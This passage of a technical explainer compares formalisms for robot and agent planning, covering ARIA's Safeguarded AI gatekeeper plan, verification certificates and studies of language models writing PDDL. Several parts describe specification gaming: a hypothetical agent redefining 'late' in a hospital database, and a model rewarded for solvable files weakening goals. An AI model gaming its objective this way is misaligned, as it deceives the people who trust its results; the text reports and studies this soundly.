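The engineer also has to make sure that the robot acts only on what it can observe. If the net had a place for "corridor blocked", the definition would allow an arc from there to "take lift". The simulated robot would then avoid every blockage despite having no way to detect it.

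### What remains provable

ARIA lists several properties a program can check when a net has finitely many states, such as whether the net can reach a given state, exceed a given number of tokens in a place, or deadlock. For plain nets, reachability is decidable even with no limit on tokens, though the worst case takes far too long in practice. Once tokens carry real numbers, a program can no longer list every state, and ARIA calls extending the guarantees to such nets an open research problem.

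No algorithm can decide reachability for all of these nets. A token can hold the value 1/2ⁿ, and a single firing can double or halve it, so the argument about hybrid automata applies here too. Converting a net into an automaton makes verification tools available, but reachability remains undecidable in general.

Simulation can still estimate the robot's 73 per cent chance of finding the nurse to within 1 percentage point, with 95 per cent confidence, in about 7,600 runs. Rare events need far more runs. If an event has a probability of one in a billion, ordinary simulation would need about 100 billion runs to reduce the standard error to 10 per cent of that probability.

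Methods that split the event into stages reduce the number of runs needed. To estimate the risk of a collision, a program could keep the runs in which two aircraft come within 10 kilometres, make copies of them, and continue until some come within 5. Multiplying the fractions that pass each stage gives the final probability. All such estimates depend on the numbers in the model, so more runs won't correct the corridor's 0.5 if it is wrong.

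A certificate can prove a bound for a particular model even though no algorithm works for all models. One kind of certificate is a function of the state that is never negative, never rises on average, and is at least 1 in every bad state. Its starting value is an upper limit on the probability of ever reaching a bad state.

Suppose the robot always takes the corridor, and the bad state is five failed attempts in a row. Let the function be 1/2⁵⁻ᵏ after k failures and 0 once the robot gets through. A failure doubles the value and a success sets it to 0, each with probability 0.5, so the average stays the same. The function starts at 1/32, so the probability of five failures is at most about 3 per cent. Checking this takes one line, but finding such a function for a complicated system is hard. Ammann proposes that AI search for the function and a small, trusted program check the result.

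### ARIA's change of course

In the more ambitious original plan, *Safeguarded AI*, Dalrymple (2024) proposed a "gatekeeper", an AI that would let another AI act only within agreed limits, backed by proofs about a mathematical model of its surroundings. The modelling language was to generalise many existing ones, including differential equations, Markov decision processes, hybrid systems and Petri nets. One question in an appendix was how to build stochastic dynamic coloured Petri nets that people could connect together.

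ARIA has since cancelled two parts of this plan. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that the agency stopped selecting a team to develop specialised machine learning because general AI models were improving faster than expected and would probably gain many of the needed abilities. ARIA moved the £18 million for that work to modelling and verification tools.

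ARIA also dropped a planned second round of projects on software-controlled physical systems and made cybersecurity the main application. This moves effort away from the systems most like a hospital robot. The first-round projects will still run to completion, according to the programme's page, *Safeguarded AI*.

The aim of a common foundation remains, but Ammann, who took over from Dalrymple as director, argues against building any single modelling language into the tools because that would limit the applications too early. The tools should instead let people express and combine many languages. Stochastic dynamic coloured Petri nets are therefore one of the formalisms ARIA is investing in, rather than its chosen standard.

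People can build and simulate these nets in Petrinaut, HASH's open-source editor, but proof methods are less advanced. In an update on Manifund's *Developing correct-by-construction world models for verification of frontier AI*, a team funded by ARIA reports that Petrinaut now uses its first method for checking properties of the nets, which uses random sampling. The team's next steps include a temporal logic for writing safety requirements and theorems for building large models from smaller ones. It expects to have theoretical work left when the programme ends in November 2027, and is already seeking funding to continue.

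## Choosing a formalism for a given task and testing the choice

A stochastic net can hold the whole medicine task, but methods for proving things about such nets are still immature. It usually makes sense to choose the simplest formalism that still gives the right decision. An engineer can look for it by answering seven questions in order:

1. What decision must come out? PDDL gives a plan, an MDP gives a policy, and a differential equation with a cost gives a speed or force at every moment.
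2. On what time scale does the agent decide? A robot that corrects its speed many times a second needs equations of motion. One that picks a route every few minutes doesn't.
3. Do the odds change the decision? If the best choice is the same for every plausible probability, the engineer can leave the probabilities out.
4. What is hidden? A POMDP is worth the extra computation only if something the agent might observe would change what it does next.
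5. Does the objective depend on history? If so, the state needs a clock, a counter or a reward machine.
6. Who must read or correct the model? A nurse can correct "the lift needs a keycard" but not a weight of 4 on squared speed.
7. Which solver can handle the task at full size? If none can, the engineer has to simplify, starting with whatever affects the decision least.

For the medicine task, the first two answers split the model into an MDP for the route and a differential equation for the last 2 metres. The third answer rules out plain PDDL for the route, because the lift is faster on average whenever the corridor's chance of success is below 2/3, and plain PDDL can't represent that probability. If the task has a deadline, the model also needs a clock.

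### Three other tasks

| Question | Carrying a table with a person | Household robot taking instructions | Software agent with an open-ended assignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | A force at every moment | An action for each situation | An action, from a list that keeps growing |
| Time scale | Milliseconds | Seconds to minutes | Seconds to weeks |
| Do odds matter? | Only for large choices, such as which way to turn | Yes, the person may drop things | Yes, but nobody has the numbers |
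| Hidden | Where the partner wants to go | What the person wants and can do | Most of the relevant facts |
| History | Who has been leading | The order of the steps | Approvals and earlier promises |
| Reader | An engineer | The resident | Whoever approves the work |
| Solver | Standard control software | A planner for factored MDPs | None for the whole task |
| Choice | Differential game with a few discrete rules | RDDL | Formal models of some parts |

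Small disturbances don't change how the robot should carry its end of the table. The approach to the nurse shows why. Random noise of size σ in the robot's motion adds (σ²/2) · d²V/dx² to the bracket in the Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman equation. With V = 2x², this term is 2σ² at any speed, so the noise raises the cost but the best speed is still −0.5x.

A pillar in the way changes the problem, because if the partner is equally likely to pass it on the left or the right, the average of the two paths leads straight into it. The robot needs a belief about which side the partner prefers, which it can update from the direction of the partner's push, and a control law for each side. This adds only two discrete options to the differential game.

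For household robots and other machines that work with people, *Intuitive Programming, Adaptive Task Planning, and Dynamic Role Allocation in Human-Robot Collaboration* describes a wider range of choices. One system built on PDDL asks the person to step in when an action doesn't have the expected effect, then continues with the plan. Another uses a POMDP to infer which assembly sequence a person has in mind from the parts and tools they use. Hierarchical task networks use fixed recipes to break a large task into smaller ones, so they can't produce a plan that the recipes don't contain. Behaviour trees arrange actions and checks in reusable branches. They react quickly, but only with actions that someone has defined in advance. The review discusses strengths and weaknesses but doesn't compare results on a shared test, so an engineer can use it to draw up a shortlist but not to rank the options.

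*Anticipate, Adapt, Act* describes a household robot system in which a language model, Llama 3.3 70B, predicts the person's next tasks. Templates turn the current task and the next one into a joint goal in RDDL, and a planner chooses the actions. The model of the person comes from 10 noisy simulations of each of 11 tasks. When making toast, for example, the simulated person reaches the kitchen with probability 0.8, picks up the bread with probability 0.625, puts it in the toaster with probability 0.6 and switches the toaster on with probability 0.625. If these steps are independent, the person makes toast unaided about 19 per cent of the time, so a plan that relied on the person completing every step would usually fail. The robot earns rewards for picking up fragile things itself and for keeping a mop nearby.

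The experiment had 30 simulated runs of five combined tasks, such as serving toast and coffee:

| Result | Language model alone | RDDL without the model of the person | Full system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 20% | 57% | 84% |
| Runs with a failure, out of 150 | 97 | 61 | 53 |
| Failures the robot recovered from | 24 | 2 | 41 |

(The paper gives 84.78 per cent for the full system's completed tasks, but its five rows average 84.0.)

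The full system prevented only slightly more failures than the RDDL baseline but recovered from far more. Since both used RDDL, the difference shows the value of modelling the person and rewarding preparation, but it is little evidence of how RDDL compares with other formalisms. The person's behaviour was simulated with the same kind of noise that the robot had learned from, and the robot could always see the full state, which it couldn't in a real home. Raising the weight on preventing and recovering from failures reduced the number of failures up to a point, after which it increased again.

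The third task is much harder to model. Suppose a hospital manager asks a software agent to reduce late medicine deliveries. The agent can read records, write code and message staff. Dixon would treat the task as a POMDP, with a language model estimating the hidden state from documents, messages and tool output. But someone still has to list the hidden states, and Dixon accepts that the true ones are generally unknown.

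None of the formalisms captures this whole assignment. They all need a fixed set of facts or variables and a fixed set of actions before planning starts, but the agent may discover halfway through that the delays come from a label printer nobody mentioned, or write a program that gives it new actions. They also need a complete objective, which the manager's request doesn't provide. The agent could reduce late deliveries by changing the definition of "late" in the database from 10 minutes to 20. An engineer who anticipates this can forbid it, but can't list every unacceptable shortcut. A POMDP can include uncertainty about what the manager wants, but only among objectives that someone has written down. The manager may not know what they want until they see the first results.

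Some parts of the assignment do fit a formalism. "No change goes live until the tests pass and a person approves it" is a short temporal logic formula. A spending limit is a numeric condition in PDDL, and a delivery rota is an ordinary scheduling problem. The hospital can enforce these parts automatically and have people review the rest.

### Signs of a wrong choice

A missing variable can be hard to notice because the model's averages may be right. Suppose the corridor is blocked all day on half of all days, but the engineer has modelled each attempt as a coin toss. First attempts succeed half the time, as predicted. The mistake appears only when the engineer looks separately at attempts that follow a failure on the same day, since these always fail. If the model were right, the chance of ten such attempts all failing would be 1 in 1,024. The general test is to group the records by something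 outside the state and see whether the outcomes differ. Dixon also uses the reverse test, removing part of a model and checking whether the decisions get worse.

If a model treats uncertain outcomes as certain, the agent's results are worse than its predictions, and it may repeat an action that has just failed. The PDDL robot plans for every trip to take 2 minutes, but its trips average 4. Before building anything, the engineer can check whether this matters by finding the best route at each probability that fits the data. If 5 of 10 corridor attempts succeeded, the true chance of success could plausibly be anywhere from 0.24 to 0.76. The best route changes at 2/3, which is inside this range, so the engineer needs more data. With 50 successes in 100 attempts, the range narrows to 0.40 to 0.60, and the lift is better throughout it.

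When a goal needs memory that the state lacks, the robot may do every step correctly but in the wrong order, and no adjustment of the rewards will fix the problem. To test for this, the engineer can look for two runs that end with the same step, only one of which deserves the reward. For example, the robot might check the label before arriving in one run but not in the other. If the model has to score both runs equally, the state needs more memory. For a small MDP, the linear program described earlier can determine whether any Markov reward would work.

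A time step that is too coarse makes the robot overshoot or lets it break a limit between decisions. Suppose the robot sets its speed by the rule −0.5x but updates it only every 3 seconds. If it starts 2 metres from the nurse, it sets off at 1 m/s and is 1 metre past the nurse by the next update. With updates every 1.5 seconds, it never overshoots. The test is to keep halving the step, adjusting any discount factor to match, until the behaviour stops changing. Steps of 0.1 and 0.05 seconds both bring the robot within 0.1 metres of the nurse after about 5.9 seconds, so 0.1 is fine enough.

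### Solving the task in a second formalism

A broader test is to write the task in another formalism and compare the decisions. In the medicine task, the PDDL plan uses the corridor and the MDP policy uses the lift, which shows that the probabilities affect the decision. If the lift took only 1.5 minutes, both would use it, and PDDL would be enough for that building.

Agreement between two versions is limited evidence, because both can leave out the same thing. If neither the MDP nor a second version with probabilities includes the nurse leaving, both will rank the lift first, even though the corridor gives a better chance of finding a nurse who leaves after 1 minute on average.

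A disagreement between versions of a task may come from a mistake in writing one of them. In *Robust Asynchronous Planning via Auto-Formalization*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2026) had language models write the same scheduling tasks in PDDL 2.1 and as constraints for CP-SAT, a scheduling solver. With 100 actions per task, the CP-SAT versions gave a correct schedule 83 per cent of the time and the PDDL versions never did. When the models planned without a solver, they succeeded 5 per cent of the time.

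PDDL 2.1 can express durations and the order of actions, so expressive power doesn't explain this gap. In PDDL, the language models had to keep facts, effects and goals consistent across a long file, whereas in a scheduling language "B starts after A ends" is a single constraint. Their PDDL files included only about 10 per cent of the required orderings and 1 per cent of the goals. An engineer should therefore consider who will write the model as well as who will read it.

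The CP-SAT models were also fairly easy to correct. In a separate set of kitchen tasks that changed during execution, accuracy rose from 46.1 to 84.5 per cent when the language model updated only the constraints that the change affected. However, *Language Models as Higher-Order Planning Formalizers* (2026) reports that formal models don't always scale to large tasks as well as people expect.

### When a language model writes the PDDL

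*Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation* (Rosa, Santos and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system. A language model reads a plain description of the task and an existing domain file, then writes the problem file. Software checks that the file parses and that its objects and facts fit the domain. A planner looks for a plan, and a program called VAL checks the plan against the file. A second language model, the critic, compares the file with the description. If anything fails, the first model receives its file and a list of the errors, and is told to fix them with the smallest possible correction. It gets up to two attempts.

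A file can parse but have no solution, for example because a connection is missing. It can also have a solution but describe the wrong task. If the medicine file leaves out the instruction to minimise cost, the planner still finds a plan, but the plan may use either route. Neither the parser nor the planner can detect this mistake, because nothing in the file shows that the hospital wanted a fast delivery.

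These are the results after repair, for prompts without a worked example:

| Model and tasks | Parses | Has a solution | Matches the reference file |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, classical planning | 100% | 100% | 93% (same meaning) |
| Opus 4.7, classical planning | 100% | 100% | 100% (same meaning) |
| GPT-5.5, tasks with durations or numbers | 100% | 100% | 7% (same contents) |
| Opus 4.7, tasks with durations or numbers | 95% | 97% | 25% (same contents) |

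The classical tasks come from Planetarium, a 2024 benchmark on which language models used to do badly. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) cites earlier results in which more than 96 per cent of the files had correct syntax but only 24.8 to 34.2 per cent had the right meaning.

The low scores in the last two rows are harder to interpret because that comparison allows different object names but otherwise requires the same objects, facts, goal and metric. A file that fails it may still be a good model of the task. However, Rosa and colleagues also found real errors, such as missing metrics and starting values.

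Feedback did more to help files pass the checks than to help them match the reference. On the tasks with durations or numbers, it raised the share of GPT-5.5's files that passed every check from 87 to 98 per cent, but the share that matched the reference stayed at 7 per cent. The critic is also unreliable. In a manual review of 24 files, it agreed with the human judgement on only 13, rejecting 8 faithful files and accepting 3 unfaithful ones. Following bad advice can damage a good file. In three other domains, repair with GPT-4.1-mini, an older model, lowered the share of matching files from 67 to 57 per cent.

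Jiang and colleagues allowed up to five rounds of feedback and also trained the models on examples. Before training, the planner solved 9.7 per cent of the files from Llama 3.1-8B that parsed. After training, it solved 80.1 per cent, and feedback raised this only to 80.7. For GPT-OSS-20B, training lowered the rate from 37.5 to 29.7 per cent, and feedback brought it back to 37.6.

Training a model only to satisfy the planner can make it less faithful. In *From Solver Feedback to Faithful Plans* (Zhang, Mao and colleagues, 2026), a small language model wrote both the domain and the problem, so it could make a task easier by changing it. When it was rewarded only for writing files the planner could solve, it succeeded on 39.8 per cent of tasks, but only 25.6 per cent were both solved and faithful. The most common fault was a weakened goal, as if the medicine had to leave the store but not reach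 the nurse. The full method also trained the model to judge and repair its own files, and reached 70.8 per cent solved and 66.3 per cent both solved and faithful. Repair added 24.6 percentage points, 17.3 of them in the first two rounds. The judge learned only from the planner's results, so such a large gain in faithfulness is surprising and needs to be replicated elsewhere.

Even a correct answer may not come from the formal model. Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues (2026), in *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers*, examined 2,000 attempts by three language models to write programs for scheduling problems, logic puzzles and block stacking. In 85 per cent of the attempts, the language model started solving the problem in its reasoning before it wrote the program. This usually only duplicated work, because the program worked out the answer again. But 9 per cent of the programs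 that ran had taken some or all of the answer from the reasoning. The 19 programs that simply printed a wrong answer from the reasoning all failed.

Amonkar and colleagues avoided almost all of this by replacing the problem's values with placeholders and supplying the values only when the program ran. This didn't lower accuracy. A hospital could do the same with the travel times. It could also change the lift's time from 3 minutes to 1 and check that the plan changes.

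### Planning without a formal model

Some language models now plan well directly from a plain description. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared this with a system in which the same model writes PDDL for a planner. On four sets of planning problems, GPT-5.4 solved between 7 and 49 per cent without PDDL and between 90 and 100 per cent with it. Gemini 3 Flash solved about 97 to 99 per cent either way. On Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, PDDL lowered Gemini 3 Flash's score from 76 to 68 per cent.

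Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, tested the search for a plan separately by giving language models finished PDDL files and no planner. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of 360 new tasks, GPT-5 solved 205, and the best classical planner solved 234 with a limit of 30 minutes per task. When the researchers replaced every meaningful name with random letters, Gemini 3.1 Pro still solved 231, so it wasn't relying mainly on familiar words. The best models released since these tests can probably do better.

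Any valid plan counted in this comparison, however long. Classical planners still have a clear advantage when a task requires the shortest or lowest-cost plan, as the medicine task does. They also need far less computation, often finding a plan within seconds on one processor core.

A language model's plan still needs checking, and a formal model makes this much easier. Corrêa and colleagues could use VAL to test every plan against the PDDL files. La Malfa and colleagues used another language model to compare each plan with a reference answer. Across three evaluations of the same plans, the success rate on one set of tasks varied by 12 percentage points.
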